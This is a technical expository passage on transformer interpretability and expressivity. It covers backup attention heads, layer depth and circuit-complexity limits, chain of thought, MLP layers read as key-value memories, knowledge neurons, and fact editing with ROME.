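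Models with the same design can rely on different heads for the same ability. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed. Some training texts included a secret code and, later, a request for it. In one copy, removing four heads in the first layer reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no such effect. In the other five copies, Xu's method identified heads in the last three layers. Removing heads from the first copy at the positions identified in one of these five had almost no effect.

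The second copy's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 27.3% without its own late heads, and to 25.1% without the four first-layer heads that mattered in the first copy. Xu concludes that both copies use those four heads. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the match would be a coincidence. Xu's control for the second copy also removed only late heads, so the drop may mean only that this copy depends on its first layer.

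### When other heads can do the same work

Wang tested copying on prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. In the smallest GPT-2, the loss averaged 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second. Wang calls the difference the induction gain. In each of six models, Wang picked the five heads that attended most strongly to the correct earlier token and replaced each head's output with its average. This is gentler than setting the output to zero, which also removes a constant contribution that later layers may rely on.

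Wang also removed a larger community of heads, chosen because their weights suggest that they communicate with one another. The table gives the percentage of the induction gain that each removal destroyed:

| Model | Total heads | Five most visible heads | Rest of the community | Whole community | Random heads, as many as the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
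| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 144 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 63.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1024 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

A value above 100 means the repeated block became harder to predict than the first. The highest figure for the five heads, 63.7% in GPT-Neo, is not good evidence because removing random heads was also very damaging there, and Wang treats that model as a caveat. The large communities are not precise circuits. The one in Pythia 2.8B, for example, contains 443 heads.

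GPT-2 medium still copied almost perfectly without its five most visible induction heads, with a loss of 0.62 nats on the repeated block. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, but this cannot fully explain the result, since removing five of Pythia 2.8B's 1024 heads eliminated 41.3% of the gain.

A further test in the smallest GPT-2 shows that heads can compensate for one another's removal. Removing the main previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the gain. Removing 24 other community heads, but none of the five induction heads, destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, far more than the sum of the two separate losses. Probably either the main head or the other 24 can supply much of the input the induction heads use, so copying fails only when both are gone. Researchers call heads that compensate like this backup heads. The total loss alone can't distinguish a backup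 that was doing the same work all along from one that became active only after the removal.

When heads work in sequence, by contrast, the losses from removing each one can add up to more than 100%. For example, if a previous-token head feeds an induction head and neither has a backup, removing either one destroys the whole ability. Real circuits contain both arrangements, so the effect of removing a head does not measure how much it contributes.

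Xu's experiments show that certain small sets of heads are necessary in one test, while Wang's show that the most visible heads are often replaceable in another. Together, these results weaken claims that a model has a single induction circuit. Differences between the tests probably explain some of the disagreement. In Xu's test, the models must identify the answer from a single matching token and rarely succeed, so backup heads have little performance to preserve. Wang's test uses a long repeated block that gives the model many more clues, so heads that are necessary for Xu's harder task can be dispensable for this one.

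When a head has several roles, the effect of removing it can also be credited to the wrong one. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removing induction heads appeared to harm learning from examples. But when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, on which such learning mainly depends, removing the other induction heads from models above a billion parameters did no more damage than removing random heads. Many function-vector heads had also begun as induction heads, so the right label for a head can depend on the stage of training.

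An interpretability researcher who finds heads whose removal breaks an ability may not have found every head that can support it. Anyone trying to remove the ability therefore has to retest the model afterwards on more than one version of the task.

### Learning in jumps with one head and smoothly with several

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested head count more directly in a small experiment. They trained models with two attention layers and a small classifier on top. Each input showed four labeled items and a fifth to label. The labels followed one of three rules, and the model had to work out which one from the examples.

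With one head per layer, accuracy rose in distinct jumps. It first stayed at 30–40%, while the model used only the fifth item and in effect guessed among the three rules. At about 75%, the model also used the labels in the examples, but not which item each label belonged to. Accuracy reached 100% when the first layer paired each item with its label and the second layer used those pairs.

Accuracy rose smoothly in models with 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads. In the two-head model, one head kept attending only to the fifth item while the other developed the full solution. The second head's attention patterns still changed abruptly, and it went through the labels-only stage around step 30,000, although this was not visible in the accuracy curve. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that circuits in large models may also change suddenly, even though the loss usually falls smoothly.

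The experiment supports this possibility, but results from a two-layer model on an artificial task can't establish how common such changes are in large models. The paper also lists a query, key and value length of 128 without specifying that the heads share it, so the models with more heads may also have had more parameters.

### Giving later layers more heads

Most designs use the same number of heads in every layer. Aggarwal (2026), in *Prism Transformer*, proposes a few wide heads in the early layers and more, narrower heads in later ones. Aggarwal argues that early layers have to capture complex local patterns and that narrow heads lack the capacity to do this. The early heads have 256 or 128 dimensions, and at least half of the layers keep the standard head count. The measured training speed stays the same.

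Aggarwal trained each model with three random seeds and compared it with a standard model of the same size:

| Parameters | Loss, same head count throughout | Loss, rising head count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 3.3748 | 3.3604 | 0.0144 |
| 354 million | 2.9944 | 2.9873 | 0.0071 |
| 757 million | 2.8106 | 2.8022 | 0.0084 |

The differences are small, between 0.2% and 0.4% of the loss, but larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.0027. The wide early heads also attended to nearer tokens than those of the standard model. This fits Aggarwal's account but does not show that insufficient rank had limited the narrow heads.

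The main comparison also does not show whether the rising schedule itself helps, because the modified models have fewer heads overall, and a model with the same smaller number of wide heads in every layer might do equally well. The result comes from a single author and models below a billion parameters, so it needs independent replication at larger scale before it justifies changing the design of a large model.

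## How many layers a step-by-step problem needs

Completing a repeated name takes two attention layers because the second needs the output of the first. Other problems involve much longer chains of dependent steps. The number of layers they need depends largely on whether a model can combine some of the steps in advance.

Nine numbered boxes each contain a slip with the number of a box. Someone starts at box 3 and follows the slips to boxes 7, 1, 9, 4, 2, 8, 6 and 5. This takes eight steps, because they can't tell which box comes next until they open the current one.

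A faster method works on all the boxes at once. In each round, we replace the slip in every box with a copy of the slip in the box it points to. Box 5, the end of the chain, points to itself.

| Box | 3 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip at the start (one step ahead) | 7 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| After round 1 (two steps) | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
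| After round 2 (four steps) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After round 3 (eight steps) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Three rounds are enough for eight pointers. Each round doubles how far along the chain each slip points, so a chain of n pointers takes log₂ n rounds (rounded up), which is 10 for a thousand pointers and 20 for a million. An attention layer is well suited to such a round because, at each box's position, a head can attend to the box named on the slip and copy its contents.

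Permutations combine in the same way. Suppose someone shuffles five cups eight times. Shuffles 1 and 2 together amount to a single shuffle, and so do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Two more rounds of pairing reduce these four to one. Pairing works because how the shuffles are grouped doesn't change the result, and two shuffles in a row take no more space to write down than one. When a computation rewrites a large memory at every step, two steps generally can't be combined into such a short description, so pairing them saves nothing.

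### Circuits of fixed depth

Complexity theorists study parallel computation with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. In the two classes of circuits most relevant to transformers, the depth stays fixed as the input length n grows, and the number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

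AC⁰ circuits have NOT gates, plus AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. TC⁰ circuits also have threshold gates, which test whether more than a given number of their inputs are on. One threshold gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs, which no AC⁰ circuit can do.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers falls within TC⁰, provided its numbers have at most about log n bits for a text of n tokens. Each sublayer multiplies, adds, exponentiates and divides, and a threshold circuit of some fixed depth can do all of this. Stacking 80 such circuits gives a deeper circuit, but its depth still doesn't grow with the length of the text. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extends the argument to models whose width grows as any polynomial in n, so extra width doesn't help either.

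This containment is a theorem, but no one has proved that TC⁰ circuits cannot compose n permutations of five items, or that they cannot decide whether a path joins two points of a graph. Most complexity theorists expect that they cannot. The claim that a fixed-depth transformer must fail at these tasks on long enough inputs depends on that conjecture.

### Precision matters more than width

Containment in TC⁰ only gives an upper limit on what fixed-depth transformers can compute. To find out exactly what they can compute, Svete, Merrill and colleagues studied transformers that receive filler tokens after the input (*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, 2026). Attention compares positions in pairs, so without filler the amount of parallel work is limited to roughly n² for an input of n tokens. A polynomial number of filler tokens removes this limit.

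With filler tokens, a fixed-depth transformer that uses a constant number of bits per number can compute exactly what AC⁰ circuits can. If the number of bits grows with log n, it can compute exactly what TC⁰ circuits can. Width makes no difference as long as each position has at least about log n bits in total, the amount needed to distinguish n positions.

A model can get those bits from many coarse numbers or from a few precise ones, but only precise numbers let it count without limit. In a majority vote over n positions, a single vote changes the average by 1/n, and this difference is eventually lost to rounding if precision stays constant as n grows. Precision beyond log n bits adds nothing further, but when depth grows with log n, constant-precision models move up to the larger class AC¹ and log-precision models to TC¹.

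These results apply to a family of models, one for each input length, which a simple algorithm must be able to construct. They do not determine which side of the divide a real model falls on. For a text of 128,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 17, close to the 16 bits that many models use per number.

### A construction with logarithmic depth

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can recognise any regular language if its depth grows with log n. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Each symbol maps every state to a next state, so reading a string means composing these maps, as with the shuffled cups.

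For eight permutations at positions 1 to 8, the construction first combines neighbouring pairs and stores the results at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8. The second level combines these results in pairs at positions 4 and 8, and the third stores the complete product at position 8. At each level, an attention head fetches the product from the previous active position, and the MLP uses a table to look up its composition with the product at the current position. Further layers write the new product and cancel the old one, which is necessary because a sublayer can only add to the residual stream.

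If every layer has its own weights, Merrill and Sabharwal need four layers per level and five more at the end:

layers = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

The brackets mean rounding up. A second version repeats the same eight layers at every level and takes 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers in total. It needs more layers per level because the model must work out which positions are still active, which involves dividing by two. In return, a single set of weights works for inputs of any length.

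For eight permutations, these formulas give 17 and 33 layers, while a model that handled one permutation per layer would need only about eight. The first construction's logarithmic depth saves layers over this method only once the chain reaches 26 permutations.

Merrill and Sabharwal use the same doubling to decide whether a path joins two points of a graph. For every pair of points, the model records whether a path of up to 2 edges joins them, then up to 4, then up to 8, and so on. A path of up to eight edges joins two points if a path of up to four leads from the first to some midpoint and another leads from there to the second. A pointer chain has only one possible midpoint, but a graph with n points has n candidates for each of the n² pairs, so the construction adds n³ filler tokens to check them all at once. It takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, and some of its heads must be able to read later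 positions as well as earlier ones.

### Training deeper and wider models on permutations

To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained standard transformers to compose even permutations of five items. There are 60 of these permutations, and the model had to give the running product at every position. One series of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1024. For each shape, they recorded the last position at which the best training run still reached 95% accuracy. The results fit two lines:

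layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

n = 7.2 log₂(width) − 41.7

According to the first line, adding 4.8 layers doubles the length a model can handle. Doubling the width adds only about seven permutations, according to the second. A model of width 512 can therefore handle about 23 permutations with 6 layers and about 313 with 24.

The 4.8 layers per doubling are close to the four in the construction. This is good evidence that depth of this order is enough in practice, although it does not show that the trained models combine permutations in pairs. The evidence that the required width grows exponentially is weaker, because it comes from four widths at a single depth and covers only a narrow range of fitted lengths, up to about 30.

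### What each additional layer adds

The results so far compare fixed depth with growing depth. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) asked whether each additional layer adds an ability. They studied transformers that have no position encodings and round all numbers to a fixed precision, except for the sums inside attention. They proved that these models are equivalent to programs in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting.

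A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare such counts. The condition may contain another count, and the program's depth is the number of counts nested inside one another. Checking that brackets match takes depth two. At each position, the program counts the opening and closing brackets so far, then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. The brackets match if there are no such positions and the totals are equal. Transformers with k layers can recognise exactly the same languages as C-RASP programs of depth k.

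To show that deeper models can recognise more, Yang and colleagues used strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as "aabbba", which has three blocks. They proved that a model with k layers can recognise the strings that start with "a" and have exactly k blocks, but that no model with k layers can do this for k + 1 blocks. The k-layer solution looks for an "a", then for a "b" with an "a" before it, then for an "a" with such a "b" before it, and so on, with one more nested count for each block.

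The proof that k layers are not enough for k + 1 blocks removes the layers one at a time. A program of depth one compares the total numbers of letters, so it ignores their order. For a deeper program, Yang and colleagues fix the beginning and end of the string so that the innermost comparisons have the same result throughout the middle. A program with one level less can then replace the original there. Repeating this leaves a program of depth one and a middle that still has room for both letters. Putting the letters there in one order gives k + 1 blocks, and the reverse order gives k + 3. Both strings have the same letter counts, so the program gives the same answer for both and is wrong on one of them. The proof does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

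In the experiments, the models had to predict which symbols could come next at each position of a valid string. This version is slightly easier, and the theory predicts that k layers can handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. For each number of blocks, Yang and colleagues trained on 800 strings of 201 to 250 letters and tested on longer ones of up to 400. A string counted as correct only if the model got every position right:

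| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most blocks predicted to be possible | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Accuracy at that number (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 62 |
| Accuracy with one more block (%) | 22 | 51 | 37 | 49 | 75 | 66 | 77 | 31 | 27 | not tested |

The results agree closely with the theorem. Five layers achieved 75% on eight blocks, which is consistent with the theorem because it rules out only a perfect solution for strings of every length. A five-layer model could still do well on most strings of 400 letters. The 62% for ten layers is a failure of training, since a solution exists.

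Strings with a given number of blocks also form a regular language, so the logarithmic construction applies to them. This is consistent with the hierarchy because the construction's depth grows with the length of the string. At 400 letters it needs 41 layers, far more than the ten layers sufficient for 12 blocks.

The experiment depends on the model having no position encodings. With a previous-token head, a model could mark every position where the letter changes and count the marks, using the same few layers for any number of blocks. Yang and colleagues also prove a hierarchy for models with common position encodings, but they need a different series of languages for it. They expect its limits to appear only on extremely long inputs.

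Nested grammar is a more natural case of depth in language. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs models that predict the next word for grammars with a fixed level of nesting, using a number of layers that grows in proportion to that level. The construction shows that this many layers are enough, but fewer might also work.

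### When the order of the text prevents pairing

For some tasks, a transformer cannot combine steps in advance because the mask hides later positions. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) used such a task to prove a limit on multi-layer models with this mask, the first such limit that does not depend on a conjecture.

The task resembles a harder version of the boxes. The text describes several sets of boxes in reverse order, so the set needed last comes first. The slips list different destinations for different code words, and the code words come at the very end. They are not available at the positions that describe the boxes, so the model cannot determine there which destinations apply. It can only do so at the end of the text, where it has to go through the sets one after another.

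Chen and colleagues proved that a model with L layers cannot follow L such steps unless its size, meaning the number of heads times the head dimension times the number of bits per number, grows as a power of n. With L + 1 layers, a model whose size grows only as a power of log n can solve the task. If every position can read the whole text, the model can again combine steps in pairs, so the number of layers need only grow with log L.

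The proof extends the Alice and Bob argument from the one-layer induction bound. Each party now holds one part of the text, and each layer is a round of messages between them. For each round, Chen and colleagues construct a large set of inputs for the earlier parts of the text, and the later parties cannot tell these inputs apart. If the set is still large after L rounds, it includes inputs with different correct answers, and the model must get some of them wrong.

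The theorem applies only when the model's size is at most n^(1/2^(4L)). For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so with a million tokens the threshold is about 1.06, which is smaller than the size of any model. A two-layer model with the 64 heads of Llama 3.1 70B, each of length 128, would have a size of 131,072 at 16-bit precision. The theorem would apply to it only for texts of at least about 10¹³¹⁰ tokens. It shows that one layer can make a large difference in principle, but it does not predict where a practical model would fail.

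### Chain of thought adds serial steps

All these limits apply to a single pass through the layers. A model that writes text makes one pass per token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a result from the last layer becomes available to the first. To follow the eight slips, a model can write "7, 1, 9, 4, 2, 8, 6, 5". Each pass only has to find the box whose number the model has just written and copy the number on its slip, much as an induction head would. With such a chain of thought, even a one-layer model of modest size can solve the task of Chen and colleagues.

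The number of written tokens grows with the number of steps, so following a thousand pointers takes a thousand tokens, whereas pairing takes ten rounds. Each token also carries little information back to the first layer, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ if the length of its chain of thought grows only with log n. The number of possible chains of this length is polynomial in n, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and select the one in which every token is what the model would have written. If the usual conjectures hold, a logarithmic number of layers is therefore more powerful than a logarithmic number of written tokens. This compares the number of steps rather than the total computation, since an additional layer processes every position and a written token adds only one.

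A transformer that writes a chain of thought with polynomially many tokens can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm. This includes evaluating an arbitrary circuit described in the input, which a model of logarithmic depth probably cannot do.

One long chain can also be much better than many short ones. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied the task of deciding which of two points in a graph is connected to a third. A single chain of polynomial length is enough, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than chance on large graphs, assuming that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable in logarithmic memory.

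Mirtaheri and colleagues made a more exact estimate by assuming that each written step can look up the neighbours of one point. Suppose a graph consists of two separate paths of length eight with randomly numbered points, and the task is to find which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a third. Seven look-ups are always enough, but any method limited to three is right exactly half the time. The look-up assumption is a simplification, but leading reasoning models behaved similarly in their experiments. Voting over more attempts did not help when the chains were below a certain length.

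Depth can also make each written step more effective. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* studies models that search a graph by writing down each node they visit and backtracking at dead ends. Two layers are enough to choose a valid move every time. The first layer puts both endpoints of each edge into that edge's record. In the second, one attention head favours unvisited neighbours and another keeps backtracking as a lower-scoring option. For k ≥ 3 layers, the paper gives a construction that also checks before each move whether the target is within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. The check does not guarantee the shortest path, and this deeper construction must attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.

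### What this means for an 80-layer model

The asymptotic limits don't rule out any specific task for Llama 3.1 70B. They describe how the required size grows with the input, and a model with a maximum text length can receive only a finite number of inputs. Its 80 layers are enough to follow eight pointers, even if it follows them one at a time.

The first formula for permutations implies that 32 layers are enough for a chain of 64 and 80 layers for a chain of 262,144, twice the maximum length of text that Llama 3.1 accepts. Merrill and Sabharwal give longer chains in their introduction, 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, but these figures omit the rounding in their formula.

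Their figures for graphs are harder to apply. According to the formula, 80 layers can handle a graph with 2.1 billion points, but the n³ filler tokens would make the input impractically long. An input of 128,000 tokens has room for only about 50 points, for which the construction needs 30 layers, so input length would be the limit rather than depth. The constructions also assume an idealised form of attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, and they use the whole stack for a single task, while a language model needs the same layers for everything else it does with the text.

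The larger uncertainty is whether training produces these solutions. The learning theorem in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* covers a two-layer model in which the first layer and part of the second are set by hand. The training data are relabelled copies of a single graph. In the paper's experiment with 16-point graphs, the model eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs. The model generalised well from training data with very little variety, but it started with most of the solution in place.

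Merrill and Sabharwal trained all of their models' weights, but the models could not learn from long sequences of permutations directly. They suspect that errors at early positions made the training signal from later ones too noisy. The models learned only when training began with sequences of two permutations and then moved on to four, eight and so on. Ordinary text does not present problems from shortest to longest, so a language model with enough layers for a long chain of steps may still never learn to use them to solve one.

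## Reading an MLP layer as a memory of keys and values

Some predictions depend more on a single fact than on a long chain of steps. To continue "The capital of Ireland is", a model must produce a word that the text does not contain, so the information has to come from its parameters. The MLP holds most of a layer's parameters, and a popular account treats it as a memory.

### From the formula to the memory

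Without the biases, and with new names for the two matrices, the MLP formula is

MLP(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

where K is the up-projection matrix turned on its side and V is the down-projection matrix, so that each has one row per neuron. Written out for m neurons, this is

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ) vₘ

Neuron i computes a score f(x·kᵢ) from the input x and its key kᵢ, then adds its value vᵢ to the residual stream in proportion to that score. Geva and colleagues call the score the neuron's memory coefficient.

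So far this is only algebra, and it holds for any MLP, even an untrained one. The empirical claim is that training gives individual neurons keys that match patterns people can recognise, and values that help predict what follows those patterns.

A toy memory with three neurons shows the arithmetic. Suppose the text is "The French city best known for its food is", and the vector at "is" has three components, for "French", "city" and "food", each equal to 1. For brevity, the table gives each value as the points it adds to the scores of four possible next words.

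| Neuron | Key (French, city, food) | Score x·k | Coefficient after ReLU | Value (Paris, Lyon, cheese, Rome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (3, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 2, 3, 0) |
| 3 | (−2, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 4) |

The output is twice the first value plus twice the second, or (6, 8, 6, 0). Lyon has the highest score, although neuron 1 alone would rank Paris first and neuron 2 alone would rank cheese first.

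### How it differs from attention

If f were the softmax function, the formula would have the same form as attention. However, an attention head computes its keys and values from the current text, whereas those of an MLP are parameters and stay the same for every text. For example, according to *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025), attention can hold the surname of a person the text has just introduced, and an MLP can hold the name of a celebrity. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the comparison between MLPs and attention to Vaswani and colleagues in the original transformer paper, and notes that a 2019 paper merged the two sublayers by giving attention a fixed set of trained keys and values.

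An MLP does not normalise its scores. In the toy memory, a softmax over the scores 2, 2 and −1 would give weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Doubling the input would barely change these weights, but it doubles the output of the ReLU version. With the input (0, −1, −1), every score is −1, so the ReLU memory adds nothing, while a softmax would still return a third of each value.

An MLP can therefore return nothing when no key matches, which attention can't do without a position set aside for the purpose. But because the MLP's coefficients don't have to sum to one, a coefficient of 2 means little without the coefficients of the other neurons and the norms of their values, and many weak matches can outweigh a strong one. For N stored pairs with keys of dimension d, *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* estimates the ratio of noise to signal at about N/(2d) with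 a ReLU, which helps by discarding negative matches. With the conventional 4d neurons, the ratio is still 2. Training can arrange keys and biases better than this estimate assumes, but the estimate is a reason to expect an MLP to return blends of many memories rather than cleanly retrieve one.

### What annotators found in 160 neurons

Geva and colleagues tested this interpretation on a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters, trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each MLP has 4,096 neurons, so the model has 65,536 keys. They sampled ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all.

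For each sampled key, they computed the memory coefficient on every prefix of every training sentence. The prefixes of "I love dogs", for example, are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They then gave the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients to an annotator, a graduate student in language processing, who looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. Annotators labelled a pattern shallow if it was a recurring word or phrase, and semantic if it was a recurring topic.

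They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16:

| Layer | Pattern | Example of a prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
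| 13 | Ends inside a time range | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
| 16 | Television shows | "From the original NBC daytime version, archived" |

A second test did not depend on the annotators' judgement. For 1600 keys, Geva and colleagues deleted one token from each of the top 50 prefixes and measured the change in the coefficient. Deleting the last token changed the coefficient more than deleting the first, but less so in the upper layers, as one would expect if the keys there respond to topics instead of final words.

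To read the values, they multiplied each one by the output embedding matrix and applied a softmax, which gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the most probable word was the one that actually followed the key's top prefix. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. The rate was much higher for some neurons. For one value in layer 15, the most probable word was "part", which was the next word in 92% of its key's top 50 prefixes, such as "owing in large part".

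A match rate of 3.5% is far above chance, but for the great majority of neurons, even in the upper layers, the value's top-ranked word is not the word that follows the key's strongest example. The test is strict, since it uses only one example per key. It also assumes that values in the middle of the model share an embedding space with the output, and Geva and colleagues suspect that this fails in the lower layers. The evidence for readable keys is still much stronger than for readable values.

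### Hundreds of memories at a time

On 4000 random prefixes from held-out text, between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active, so a typical output mixes hundreds of values. Geva and colleagues compared the top-scoring word for the whole layer's output with the top-scoring word for each neuron. In every layer, the output's top word matched none of the neurons' top words in at least 68% of cases, as with Lyon in the toy example. When a neuron's top word did match, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. The model may store very frequent continuations in single neurons and combine many neurons to produce the rest.

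The same blending happens between layers. Adding an MLP's output usually leaves the residual stream's top-ranked word unchanged. When that word changes, the new one is rarely the MLP's top-ranked word and more often a compromise that ranked first in neither.

The key-value reading therefore describes the parts of the layer well but is not enough to predict its output. Someone who knew the pattern each of the 4096 neurons responds to and the word it most promotes would still need the neurons' coefficients and the residual stream they add to.

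### Do single neurons store facts?

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) went further and proposed that a handful of neurons express a given fact. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score a neuron, they raised its activation in steps from zero to its actual level and added up the effect of each step on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored high across several wordings of the same fact, since those neurons should reflect the fact and not the phrasing.

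This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, out of 36,864. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and facts of different kinds shared 0.09.

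The small number of neurons is partly due to the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five. A 29% drop also leaves most of the probability intact. The neurons clearly contribute to the answer, but the experiment does not show that the fact is stored only in them.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They looked for the neurons in BERT responsible for choosing between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those". One neuron appeared for 93% of the nouns tested with "this" and 75% of those tested with "that". A second neuron appeared for every noun tested with "these" or "those". Grammatical number is therefore at least as easy to localise as a fact such as the capital of Ireland, and its neurons are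 in the same top layers.

Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words, including ones not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron seems to track which words occur together more than it tracks a rule of grammar. The edits changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases.

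Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a 2022 method from Meng and colleagues. ROME treats the down-projection matrix of one MLP as a store of associations and edits it so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen subject. After one edit, GPT-2 XL continued "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

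The key-value reading would predict the failure to reverse. A key that responds to "Canada" and a value that favours "Rome" link "Canada" to "Rome", but not "Rome" to "Canada". The tooth pain result also fits if the two expressions produce vectors that match different keys. If knowledge has to survive rewording and reversal, these results are strong evidence against calling the contents of an MLP knowledge. They are much weaker evidence against Geva and colleagues' claim that neurons match patterns and promote continuations, a claim that Niu and colleagues accept.

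### Why locating a fact did not help to edit it

ROME edits a layer chosen by a procedure called causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", causal tracing adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which in one example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. It then restores the original outputs of the MLPs in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. On average, restoring fairly early layers recovered the most probability, so these seemed the right ones to edit.

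Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers outside the range people usually edit. If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, edits should work best there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

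Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task where the edited model had to give the right answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses.

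Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what five or ten others have added to the residual stream. Many layers could store a fact, and some do. Tracing shows where information about the answer passes through the model, but an edit has to be made where it can override the old answer.

This also weakens a common form of argument in interpretability, in which a researcher finds a component, changes it, and takes the resulting change in behaviour as proof that the component was the right one. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example in which the best possible edits at random places in the model worked as well as retraining the whole model for the desired behaviour. A successful edit is then little evidence for a claim about location unless edits elsewhere fail. (The layers through which a fact reaches the answer are the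 subject of the next section.)

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The annotations of Geva and colleagues suggest that a key does not always match a single pattern. For one key in layer 5, 21 of the 25 top prefixes end in "press", sometimes as a verb (to press a button) and sometimes as a noun (a press conference), and two others end in "switched". Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Such neurons probably arise because a model has more patterns to represent than it has neurons, so it represents some patterns as combinations of neurons.

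Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this. Such a network takes a vector y from the model, here the MLP's output, and learns to rebuild it from a large set of features of which only a few are active:

features = ReLU(y W_enc + b_enc)

y ≈ features × W_dec + b_dec

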